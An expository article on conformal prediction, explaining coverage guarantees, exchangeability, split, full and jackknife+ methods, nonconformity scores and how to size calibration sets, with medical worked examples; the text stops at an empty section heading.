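# Conformal prediction in practice: how coverage guarantees are made, checked and used

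## What a coverage guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty of a predictive model's output. Instead of the model's single answer, it gives a set of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses in advance. The model can be anything from a simple linear regression to a large neural network, because the method treats the learning algorithm as a black box (Sesia and Favaro, 2026, *Elements of Conformal Prediction for Statisticians*).

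An image classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into a dozen diagnoses might output "benign, 93%" for a new photograph. The usual training does not guarantee that about 93 of every hundred lesions with this output are benign, though a doctor will naturally read it that way. The real figure might be 70.

Conformal prediction, applied to the same classifier, returns a short list instead: benign mole, seborrhoeic keratosis, melanoma. An easy photograph may get a list of one diagnosis, and a hard one a list of six. A theorem backs the claim that lists made this way contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. That 90% describes the procedure over many photographs, whereas the 93% is the model's own estimate for one photograph and has no such guarantee.

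A *prediction set* is the list of answers the method gives for a case. When the answer is a number, such as a blood pressure, the set is usually an interval. *Coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true answer, or the observed share of cases in which it does. The user chooses the *miscoverage level*, α (alpha), which is the share of misses they will accept, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90% coverage. The method also needs a *calibration set* of labelled cases that the developers keep out of training and use only to set a threshold. The opening example in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses about 500 images for calibration. The threshold applies to a *nonconformity score*, which measures how badly a candidate answer fits a case according to the model. A common choice is one minus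 the model's probability for that answer. The prediction set contains every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

### The guarantee as a formula

Write X for the input of a new case, Y for its true answer and C(X) for the prediction set. The guarantee is then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Most misreadings of the coverage formula come from the P, which stands for probability. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that this probability is "over everything that is random", which includes the calibration cases as well as the new one.

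We can imagine a great many hospitals that all use the same classifier. Each draws its own 500 labelled photographs from the same population of patients, sets its own threshold, and uses it to produce a prediction set for one new patient. With α = 0.1, at least 90% of these sets will contain the patient's true diagnosis, apart from chance variation. This does not guarantee that any one hospital will reach 90% over its next thousand patients, or that a particular patient has a 90% chance of a correct set given everything the doctor can see about them.

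Coverage cannot be much higher than the target either. If the method breaks ties between scores at random, Angelopoulos and Bates give an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. With 500 cases and α = 0.1, coverage lies between 90% and 90.2%.

This precision can mislead, because a procedure can have exact coverage and still be useless. One that ignored the photograph, returning all twelve diagnoses nine times out of ten and an empty list the tenth time, would have exactly 90% coverage. A bad model can also meet the target, but its sets will be larger. If the scores are random noise, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain, the sets are random samples of the possible labels, just large enough to meet the target. For numerical answers, the interval can even become infinitely wide. Anyone judging a claim of 90% coverage therefore also needs to know how large the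 sets are.

### What exchangeability allows and what breaks it

The guarantee rests on one assumption about the data, which is that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*. This means that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order we list them. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe the order as a random shuffle once we know the unordered collection of values. The new case is therefore equally likely to take any rank by score among the calibration cases, and the proof of the guarantee builds on that fact.

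Suppose a clinic has 600 patient records from last year, one per patient. A clerk shuffles the folders, pulls out 500 for calibration and then pulls one more to stand in for a new patient. Each of those 501 folders was equally likely to come last, so the records are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a folder already pulled cannot come up again. Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, which are separate draws from one fixed distribution, are always exchangeable too, so exchangeability is a weaker requirement than i.i.d.

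A quirk that all the cases share also doesn't break exchangeability. If the clinic's only scanner gives every image a yellowish tint, the calibration images and the new patient's image have the same tint, so coverage is unaffected. But if the clinic replaces the scanner, the calibration images come from the old machine and every new image comes from the new one, so a new case is no longer interchangeable with the rest. Coverage might stay near 90% or drop far below it, and the theorem can't be used to predict which.

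A slow trend causes the same problem but is harder to notice. The clinic's patients may get older each year, or a screening campaign may bring in people with earlier and fainter lesions. The newest case then differs systematically from the cases before it.

Checking a coverage guarantee on shuffled historical data can mislead, because shuffling makes the records exchangeable by construction. A team that pools three years of records unused in training, shuffles them, calibrates on one half and tests on the other will find coverage close to 90% almost regardless of what changed during those years. This is a fair test of the team's code but weak evidence about coverage for patients who arrive in year four.

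The guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning that if the data are exchangeable, it holds whatever their distribution. It also holds for a calibration set of any size, whereas many classical results hold only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Angelopoulos and colleagues contrast this with nonparametric statistics, which also avoids rigid formulas for the data but commonly assumes that the distribution is smooth. The guarantee still depends on exchangeability, the assumption most likely to fail in use, so a supplier who advertises it as assumption-free is leaving out an important condition.

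### Marginal, conditional and calibration-conditional coverage

"90% coverage" can refer to several quantities that are often confused. *Marginal coverage*, the quantity in the formula above, is the average coverage over all cases and over the random draw of the calibration set. *Conditional coverage* is coverage for a particular kind of case, such as one patient group or one input value. *Calibration-conditional coverage* is coverage on future cases given one fixed calibration set, which is what a hospital gets once its threshold is in place.

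Prediction sets can meet their target for average coverage while failing an entire group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B, where the sets always contain the truth for A and never for B, so marginal coverage still meets a 90% target. Better calibration data of the same kind will not generally fix this, because no distribution-free method can guarantee coverage at every possible input value and still return usefully small sets.

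Calibration-conditional coverage, the coverage achieved with a particular calibration set, is a less serious concern. An unlucky draw of calibration cases can leave a hospital somewhat below its target, but the likely shortfall shrinks as the calibration set grows. A guarantee of calibration-conditional coverage requires both a coverage level and a probability of reaching it, while the marginal guarantee requires only α. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* makes a similar distinction in learning theory between results about general prediction rules, which usually involve both an accuracy and a probability of achieving it, and results about directly predicting particular new cases, which involve a single error probability.

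### Why a model's own probabilities carry no such guarantee

Most neural-network classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but softmax does not compare them with how often each diagnosis turns out to be right. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that building a prediction set directly from them, by adding diagnoses from most to least probable until the total passes 90%, fails to provide coverage. The procedure would work with the true probabilities, but the softmax numbers are only estimates and may be badly overfitted, meaning that they match the training data far better than they match new cases.

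To construct a 90% Bayesian credible interval, the analyst writes down a model of how the data arise, adds prior beliefs about the model's unknown quantities, updates those beliefs on the data and reports a range that holds 90% of the resulting probability. That probability depends on the model, so the interval can contain the truth less than 90% of the time if the model is wrong. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure with normally distributed (bell-shaped) errors. If the errors really are normal but the model puts their standard deviation at half its true value, the nominal 90% interval contains the truth for only about 59% of patients. More data may correct this if the model has the right form, but even unlimited data may not if the form is wrong.

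This error is visible in a calibration set, where about four in ten of the true values fall outside their intervals. Conformal prediction would widen every interval to roughly double its width, so that nine in ten of the true values fall inside. This correction doesn't require knowing what went wrong in the model.

Strong assumptions can provide a stronger guarantee when they are true. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of the textbook prediction interval for linear regression. If the relation is linear and the errors are normal with constant spread, that interval has exactly the stated coverage at every input value. This is conditional coverage, which a distribution-free method cannot deliver in general. So the choice depends on which assumptions the user can defend. A formula for the errors may be quite safe for a laboratory instrument with well-understood noise, but it seems hard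 to justify for a neural network that reads photographs.

In practice, practitioners combine these approaches by basing the nonconformity score on softmax outputs or Bayesian predictive densities. Both work well, and a better model produces smaller sets. Tibshirani and colleagues prove a version of this. Among all methods with valid coverage for exchangeable data, the one with the most efficient sets on average is a conformal predictor that scores each answer by the inverse of its true conditional density, so answers that are likely given the input get low scores. That density is unknown in real problems, but a good model approximates it better than a poor one.

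### History

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999. Vovk had studied under Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, where he worked on what makes a finite sequence look random, and the nonconformity score grew out of that work. Statisticians had come close to the idea much earlier with tolerance regions, which Wilks described in 1941. In 1998, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik's *Learning by Transduction* set out a first version for the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a subset of the training cases, called support vectors. Their algorithm gives the new case each of its two possible labels in turn, refits the machine, and derives a confidence level from the share of cases that become support vectors. They called this *transduction*, which Gammerman's lecture text *Machine Learning* (2025) explains as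 going from particular past examples to particular future ones without general knowledge in between. In a test on handwritten 2s and 7s from US postal data, with 800 training examples, the new algorithm made 5 errors in 100 and the ordinary support vector machine made 1. Gammerman and colleagues therefore took the prediction from the ordinary machine and used their own method only for the confidence, and later practice has largely done the same.

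The transductive approach, now called full conformal prediction, requires fitting a new model for every candidate answer to every new case. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced an "inductive" version, which trains the model once and sets its threshold on separate data. This version, now called *split conformal prediction*, is the most widely used form today. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003 while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005; second edition 2022) with Vovk and Gammerman. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) grew out of a lecture Shafer gave in San Diego in February 2007. During the 2010s Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues introduced the method to more American statisticians, and by the end of the decade it was well established in machine learning. Angelopoulos and Bates wrote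 their 2021 tutorial for practitioners, with working code, and published it in a journal as *Conformal Prediction* (2023). The 2026 overview by Sesia and Favaro is a good recent guide for newcomers who know some statistics, and the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues contains the proofs.

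## Calibrating a prediction set

Split conformal prediction gets its threshold from a short calculation on the calibration set.

### The split conformal algorithm

1. Divide the labelled data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases. Train the model on the training set only.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y) for an answer y to an input x. For a numerical forecast, the simplest score is the absolute residual, the distance between the forecast and the true value.
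3. Compute the score of every calibration case with its true answer, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The k-th smallest score is the threshold, q.
5. For a new input x, compute s(x, y) for every possible answer y. The prediction set contains each answer whose score is no larger than q.

Step 4 uses n + 1 because the new case also takes a place in the ranking. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula gives k = 10 and coverage of 10/11, or about 91%. Using n instead would give k = 9 and coverage of only 9/11, or about 82%.

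If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) then sets the threshold to infinity, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. This happens with fewer than 9 calibration cases for a 90% target, fewer than 19 for 95% and fewer than 99 for 99%. A sensible calibration set is much larger than these minimums, as the next section explains.

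### Why the guarantee holds

The developer fixes the score function before looking at the calibration cases. If the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, their scores are too. If no two scores are equal, the score of the new case's true answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all n + 1 scores.

The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the answer's score is at or below q, the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens when at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller, which is the same as the new score having rank k or lower. That is k of the n + 1 equally likely ranks, so

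P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1).

Rounding up makes k at least (n + 1)(1 − α) but less than (n + 1)(1 − α) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds:

1 − α ≤ k/(n + 1) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

When scores tie, the lower bound still holds, because ties can only let more answers into the set, but the upper bound can fail. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, describes a score that equals zero whenever the true label is the model's first choice. If the model's first choice is right for 95% of cases and the target is 90%, the threshold is zero and coverage is 95%. Breaking ties at random restores the upper bound, though Angelopoulos and Bates note that practitioners usually skip this step.

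The calibration cases must also stay out of training for the proof to hold. If the model were trained on them, overfitting would lower their scores, so a new case's score would tend to rank near the top. Barber and colleagues expect intervals based on training residuals to miss their target coverage in ordinary use, and they construct an extreme example in which coverage is zero.

### Two worked examples

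Suppose a hospital has a model that forecasts how many minutes an operation will take. The hospital calibrates the model on 19 past operations, with α = 0.1. Since (n + 1)(1 − α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest absolute residual. If the three largest residuals are 6.4, 7.0 and 12.5 minutes, the threshold is 7.0 minutes. For a new operation with a forecast of 50 minutes, the interval is 43 to 57 minutes. The procedure's coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

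A 95% target would give k = 19 and a threshold of 12.5, so the interval for the same forecast would be 37.5 to 62.5 minutes. One unusually long operation in the calibration set would then determine the width of every interval. A 99% target would give k = 20, which is more than the 19 calibration scores, so the interval would be infinitely wide.

For classification, suppose the earlier skin-lesion classifier has only three diagnoses: mole, keratosis and melanoma. The score for a diagnosis is one minus the model's probability for it. If the 18th smallest of 19 calibration scores is 0.75, the prediction set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25.

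| Photograph | Mole | Keratosis | Melanoma | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Mole |
| Ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Mole, keratosis |
| Very ambiguous | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | All three |

A better model would have a lower threshold. If the threshold fell to 0.5, a set would include only diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.5, and the very ambiguous photograph would get an empty set. Boman explains that empty sets become common only when α is higher than the model's error rate. A developer can add the model's first choice to any empty set, which can only increase coverage.

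### Scores for numerical answers

The absolute residual gives every case an interval of the same width. A routine operation and a complicated one both get 14 minutes, which may be far too wide for the first and too narrow for the second, even if coverage is exactly right on average.

The scaled residual is the score |y − f(x)|/σ(x), where f(x) is the forecast and σ(x) is an estimate of how large its error is likely to be for that input. The interval is f(x) ± qσ(x). If q = 1.8, an operation with σ = 2 minutes gets a margin of 3.6 minutes either way, while one with σ = 10 minutes gets 18 minutes.

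Developers often get σ(x) by training a neural network to output the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the real answers are usually not normally distributed, so this estimate might be unreliable even with unlimited data. Calibration corrects the overall scale of σ(x) but not its relative errors, so if σ(x) is too small for emergency operations compared with planned ones, emergency patients will still get intervals that are too narrow.

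Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès proposed *conformalized quantile regression* in 2019. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the true values falls. For a 90% target, the developer trains one model to estimate the 5% quantile for each input and another to estimate the 95% quantile. In training the 95% model, each minute by which the true value exceeds the estimate adds 0.95 to the penalty, and each minute by which it falls below the estimate adds 0.05. The total penalty is therefore lowest when about 5% of the true values exceed the estimate.

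If the two estimates are l(x) and u(x), the score is

s(x, y) = max{l(x) − y, y − u(x)}.

The score is positive when the true value lies outside the estimated range and negative when it lies inside. The calibrated interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q. If the models estimate a range of 42 to 60 minutes and q = 3, the interval becomes 39 to 63 minutes. If the original ranges were too wide, q can be negative. With q = −2, this interval would narrow to 44 to 58 minutes.

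The correction q is the same number of minutes for every operation, so any variation in width comes from the quantile models. Angelopoulos and Bates consider this method often the best choice for numerical answers, especially when the developer knows α in advance. The uncalibrated ranges usually have fairly good coverage, and their coverage for each input approaches the right level as the training data grow.

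### Scores for classification

The score defined as one minus the class probability is often called LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier". *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) explains that it gives the smallest sets on average if the model's probabilities are correct. Its disadvantage is uneven coverage. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the sets tend to omit the true class too often in hard groups of cases and less often than intended in easy ones.

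Romano, Matteo Sesia and Candès introduced *adaptive prediction sets* (APS) in 2020 to make coverage more even. A label's score is its probability plus the probabilities of all the labels the model ranks above it. For the ambiguous photograph above, the scores are 0.55 for mole, 0.85 for keratosis and 1.00 for melanoma. Angelopoulos and Bates give a version that adds labels to the set from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the threshold.

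Suppose calibration with this score gives a threshold of 0.95. The ambiguous photograph now gets all three diagnoses, including the melanoma that the simpler score left out. The clear photograph gets two, because 0.93 is just below 0.95.

With hundreds of classes, this can produce very long sets, because the model spreads a little probability over many labels that are almost certainly wrong. *Regularized adaptive prediction sets* (RAPS) add a penalty to the APS score:

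λ × max(0, rank − k_reg).

Here the rank is the label's position when labels are sorted from most to least probable, k_reg is the number of top-ranked labels that receive no penalty, and λ is the penalty added for each rank after those. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) reports using λ = 0.01 and k_reg = 5 for a data set of 100 classes, which adds 0.20 to the score of the label ranked 25th. A developer who tunes these settings needs labelled cases beyond those in the calibration set.

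Boman compared several scores on public collections of photographs, averaging set size over coverage targets from the model's own accuracy up to 99.9%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a standard network, ResNet-50, gave sets of 15.5 labels with APS and 9.9 with RAPS. But on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, RAPS sets were slightly larger, at 1.35 labels compared with 1.19 for APS. Boman used the same penalty setting throughout, so tuning it might improve the RAPS figures.

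In this benchmark, a score based on the distance between the model's output for a case and the average output for calibration cases of the same class usually did better than either method. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it gave sets of 2.8 labels, compared with 6.7 for APS. The choice of score can therefore more than halve the size of the sets without any change to the model.

Comparisons of set size are fair only at equal coverage. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports sets of about two labels out of seven for LAC at a 90% target, and larger sets for APS and RAPS. However, APS and RAPS had median coverage close to 95%, while LAC averaged near the target and fell below it in at least a quarter of runs. Correct calibration brings any score without ties close to 90%, so the extra coverage isn't a benefit of the APS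 score itself. One possible cause is the rule of including the label that takes the cumulative score past the threshold, which makes sets larger than the guarantee requires.

### Why a bad model keeps its coverage

The rank argument does not require the model to be accurate. Suppose a fault in the hospital's data makes the model forecast 60 minutes for every operation. The calibration residuals will be larger, and the 18th smallest might be 40 minutes instead of 7. Every patient then gets an interval of 20 to 100 minutes. These intervals still have 90% coverage, but they don't help in planning the day's operations. If the fault appeared only after calibration, exchangeability would fail and coverage might fall below 90%.

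A good model still produces uninformative prediction sets if the score is bad. If every answer got the same score, for example, every set would contain every possible answer. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that sets are small for easy inputs and large for hard ones only if the scores roughly rank the inputs by the size of the model's error.

### Full conformal prediction

Splitting the data is a problem when labelled cases are scarce. If a hospital has data on 60 past operations and sets 30 aside for calibration, it trains its model on only half the data, which makes the model worse and the intervals wider. If it sets only 10 aside, the threshold depends heavily on which 10 they are.

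*Full conformal prediction* uses every labelled case for both training and calibration. To decide whether 50 minutes belongs in the prediction set for a new patient, the developer adds the patient to the n labelled cases with 50 minutes as the label and retrains the model on all n + 1. If the new patient's residual is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other n residuals, 50 goes into the set. The developer repeats this procedure for every other candidate value.

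When the candidate is the true answer, the n + 1 cases are exchangeable and the model was trained on all of them, so the rank argument applies as before. Coverage is again at least 1 − α, provided the training algorithm does not depend on the order of the cases.

The problem is the amount of computation. For 100 new patients and 200 candidate durations, the developer must train the model 20,000 times. Barber and colleagues mention shortcuts for a few algorithms, including linear regression and ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. For models similar to ridge regression, *Approximate full conformal prediction in an RKHS* (2026) describes an approximation that needs less computation and keeps the 1 − α guarantee.

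Full conformal prediction does not always give smaller sets, even though its model learns from more data. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, identify an effect that can make the sets larger. Retraining with a candidate label makes the model favour that label, even when it is wrong. If there are few similar cases to counteract this, retraining can raise a wrong label's probability enough for it to enter the set.

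Adding a candidate label to the data and retraining pulls a model toward that label. The size of this pull can be calculated for Bayesian models, which average over many plausible versions of the model. Let p be the probability that one version gives to the candidate label. Adding the label gives more weight to versions with a high p, and the average probability rises by Var(p)/E(p), the variance of p divided by its mean. If two equally plausible versions give a label probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the average is 0.30 before retraining and about 0.43 after it. If both versions give 0.3, the average doesn't change.

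The pull is therefore strongest where a lack of data leaves the model least certain, which is also where developers most want to avoid splitting their data. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and a network of scientific papers, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the difference in set size between the two methods shrank as they added calibration cases or removed input features, until the method that had given larger sets gave smaller ones. So scarce data alone isn't enough reason to expect smaller sets from full conformal prediction.

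### Jackknife+ and cross-conformal prediction

The *jackknife+*, which Barber and colleagues introduced, costs less than full conformal prediction and still uses every case for training. It works as follows for numerical forecasts:

1. For each labelled case i, train a model on the other n − 1 cases.
2. Compute Rᵢ, the absolute residual of this model on the case it did not see.
3. Use the same model to make a forecast fᵢ(x) for the new input.
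4. The lower end of the interval is the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest value of fᵢ(x) − Rᵢ, where the brackets mean rounding down. The upper end is the k-th smallest value of fᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.

With 19 cases and α = 0.1, the jackknife+ interval runs from the 2nd smallest lower value to the 18th smallest upper value. The older jackknife uses the same residuals but puts them all around one forecast from a model trained on the full data. The two intervals are almost identical if leaving out one case hardly changes the model, but the older method can have zero coverage if the model is unstable. Barber and colleagues show this with an artificial algorithm that always predicts worse from n cases than from n − 1.

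The jackknife+ guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α, so a user who asks for 90% is guaranteed only 80%. Coverage can be nearly that low. Barber and colleagues construct examples in which it is at most 1 − 2α plus a term that shrinks slowly as n grows. With a million cases and a 90% target, this upper limit is about 82%.

In practice, coverage is usually close to 1 − α. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), which applies the jackknife+ to polynomial models that stand in for slow engineering simulations, also describes this as the usual result. Barber and colleagues partly explain it by showing that if removing one training case changes a forecast by more than ε with probability at most ν, an interval with 2ε added at each end has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν.

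A nearest-neighbour model, which averages the answers of the K most similar past cases, shows how much data this result needs. Removing a case changes the forecast only if that case is one of the K neighbours, which has probability K/n, so ε = 0 and ν = K/n. With five neighbours and a 90% target, the bound exceeds the general 80% only with more than 8,000 cases.

*Cross-conformal prediction*, which Vovk proposed in 2015, reduces the number of models to train. The developer divides the data into K groups, called folds, and trains K models, leaving out one fold each time. Each case gets a residual from the model trained without it. A candidate answer enters the prediction set if enough of these residuals are at least as large as the candidate's distance from the same model's forecast for the new case. The set can consist of several separate intervals. Barber and colleagues' closely related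 method, CV+, always gives one interval, which contains the cross-conformal set.

Both methods have a guarantee slightly below 1 − 2α. With 200 cases, ten folds and a 90% target, Barber and colleagues' formula gives about 71%. The main figures from their comparison, for a 90% target, are as follows:

| Method | Number of trainings | Guaranteed coverage | Typical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 90% | About 90% |
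| Full conformal | One per new case and candidate answer | 90% | About 90%, or higher if the model overfits |
| Jackknife+ | n | 80% | About 90% |
| Jackknife-minmax | n | 90% | Above 90% |
| CV+ and cross-conformal | K | Slightly below 80% | 90% or slightly higher |

The jackknife-minmax restores the full guarantee by using the lowest and highest of the n forecasts, but Barber and colleagues find its intervals generally too wide. They recommend the jackknife+ over the older jackknife as a practical choice. For some models, the jackknife+ can take much less computation than n trainings. A random forest averages many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the cases, so the developer can get the forecast without case i by ignoring the trees that used it. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) develops the method for such ensembles.

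Split conformal prediction seems the safer choice for a user who must promise 90% coverage in a contract or a safety case, even though it wastes data. The jackknife+ is better suited to a stable model and a small data set, when coverage that is usually near 90% is enough.

### Full conformal prediction for image classifiers

Full conformal prediction has long been impractical for image classifiers with many classes. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, September 2026) estimates that on ImageNet, retraining by the usual gradient descent, which improves a model in many small steps, would take about 500 seconds per image. The paper's method takes about 0.03 seconds on one graphics processor.

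The method starts from CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions and can therefore classify images before it has seen any labelled examples. Only a simple classifier on top of CLIP needs retraining. A fast solver updates this classifier for each candidate label instead of refitting it from scratch, which cuts the time to 0.33 seconds. A quick first pass with the original CLIP scores discards unlikely labels, so the slower full conformal step runs only on the rest. For a 90% target, the first pass may miss the true label in 0.5% of cases and the full conformal step in 9.5%, so together they miss it in at most 10%.

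Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu tested this on 11 image collections with an average of 16 labelled images per class, repeating each test 50 times. The split method used half of these images to train the classifier and half to calibrate it. These are the averages for a 90% target:

| | Split, gradient descent | Split, fast solver | Full, fast solver | Full, with first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean labels per set | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
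| Median labels per set | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Sets with one label | 64.0% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% |
| Runs with coverage of at least 89.5% | 77.1% | 71.3% | 77.6% | 81.8% |

With the same fast solver, full conformal prediction produced sets averaging 2.2 labels, compared with 2.7 for the split method. But the split method trains only once, so it can use slower gradient descent, which removes the difference in the mean. Full conformal prediction still produced a smaller typical set and more sets with a single label. The first pass also made a run more likely to reach its target, partly because dividing the permitted error between two steps is slightly conservative.

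Hard images are an exception, because full conformal prediction can give them very large sets. On ImageNet with a 95% coverage target, it gave a single label for 27.9% of images, compared with 20.1% for split conformal prediction, but its sets were larger on average (5.7 labels against 4.2). Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu attribute the very large sets partly to retraining on each candidate label, an effect that Zargarbashi and colleagues also describe.

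The fast solver also removes the method's formal guarantee, because one of its stabilizing terms comes from the calibration images alone and the solver therefore does not treat the new image exactly like the others. Exact retraining gave nearly identical results in tests, which suggests the practical effect is small. With only four labelled images per class, however, coverage averaged 88.2% for a 90% target, and only 27% of runs reached 89.5%. Exact retraining had almost the same shortfall, and Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu leave its cause to future work.

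## Choosing the size of the calibration set and auditing the result

A hospital that calibrates its classifier on ten photographs gets the same marginal guarantee as one that uses ten thousand. But a hospital draws only one calibration set and keeps the resulting threshold for months or years. With ten photographs, its actual coverage could easily be 80% or 98%.

### How coverage varies between calibration sets

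Suppose the calibration scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The coverage of a fixed threshold is then the share of all future scores that fall at or below it. Replace each calibration score by its percentile among all possible scores, written as a number from 0 to 1. This gives n independent numbers spread evenly over that range. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, so its coverage is the k-th smallest of these n numbers, which has a known distribution:

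C ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

The calibration-conditional coverage C has the same distribution for every model, score and data set that meets the assumption. Its mean is the marginal coverage, m = k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/(n + 2)). At α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.03 for 100 calibration cases and about 0.01 for 1,000.

The chance of a bad calibration comes from a binomial calculation. Coverage is below 85% exactly when at least k of the n calibration scores lie below the 85th percentile of all scores, and each score does so with probability 0.85. For a 90% target, the results are as follows:

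| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage reached with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 35% | 20% | 74.1% |
| 50 | 0.041 | 43% | 11% | 82.6% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 45% | 5.5% | 84.8% |
| 200 | 0.021 | 47% | 1.5% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 48% | Almost zero | 88.4% |

A larger calibration set makes shortfalls below 90% coverage smaller but no less likely, because the distribution of coverage stays centred near the target. With 1,000 cases, coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%, which is good enough for most purposes. Halving the spread takes four times as many cases. Staying within one percentage point of the target in nine calibrations out of ten takes roughly 2,500 cases.

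The size of the prediction sets also depends on which cases are drawn for calibration. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) measures this by the variance of the average set size across calibration sets. The size varies more for methods that calibrate separately around each input, because only a few calibration cases affect each threshold.

### A test on colon tissue

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured this spread using a classifier that assigned patches of microscope images of colon tissue to nine tissue types. They trained the classifier on 10,000 patches, then drew many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 patches and measured the coverage of each resulting threshold on other patches. Average coverage was above the 90% target, but with ten calibration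 patches, 19% of the thresholds had coverage below 85%.

The Beta distribution gives almost the same figure. With ten cases and a 90% target, k = 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores lie below the 85th percentile, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197. With 200 patches, the calculated chance of coverage below 85% falls to 1.5%, and Kladny and colleagues report that shortfalls of this size disappeared in their experiment.

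In a 2026 paper in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Kladny and colleagues conclude that the usual guarantee effectively assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, which they consider infeasible in a clinic. They also worry that a guarantee that holds for any sample size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to calibrate on too few cases. They still consider conformal prediction valuable when the calibration set is large enough.

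The criticism doesn't apply to methods that state a confidence level as well as a coverage level, as Kladny and colleagues point out. Their examples are learn-then-test, risk-controlling prediction sets and PAC ("probably approximately correct") confidence sets. Split conformal prediction can provide the same type of guarantee. Kladny and colleagues seem too pessimistic in arguing that this version is informative only with very large calibration sets. With 200 calibration cases, the usual threshold gives 95% confidence that coverage is at least 86%, and a more cautious threshold can guarantee 90% coverage at the same confidence with far fewer cases.

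### Guaranteeing a minimum coverage

Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that its coverage is at least 90%. The most cautious finite threshold is the largest calibration score. With n calibration cases, its coverage is below 90% only if every calibration score lies below the 90th percentile, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.052 for 28 cases and 0.047 for 29, so the hospital needs at least 29. For 95% coverage it needs 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049, and for 99% coverage it needs 299.

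Statisticians call such a threshold a *tolerance limit*, meaning that it bounds at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. Engineers also use the 59-case rule in nuclear licensing. *Cross-conformal predictors* (2012) uses the name "expectation tolerance region" for the weaker, marginal guarantee. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that split conformal prediction also has the stronger guarantee and showed how to derive it from the classical theory of tolerance regions that Wilks began.

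With more data the hospital can use a lower threshold. It needs the smallest k for which there is at most a 5% chance that k or more of the n scores lie below the 90th percentile. The following table compares this k with the usual one. The last column is an estimate for numerical forecasts with normally distributed errors.

| Calibration cases | Usual k | k for 95% confidence | Average coverage with the higher k | Extra interval width |
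|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27 | 29 | 96.7% | About a third |
| 100 | 91 | 96 | 95.0% | About 20% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 916 | 91.5% | About 5% |

So 29 cases are enough to make the promise, but the intervals are much wider than they would be with more data.

Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which replaces α by

α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the accepted chance of falling short, here 0.05. With 1,000 cases this means calibrating for 93.9% coverage, more than the exact calculation requires. With 100 cases the correction is 0.12, larger than α itself, so the formula gives no usable threshold. Developers with small calibration sets should therefore use the exact binomial calculation.

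### Small-sample corrections from 2025 and 2026

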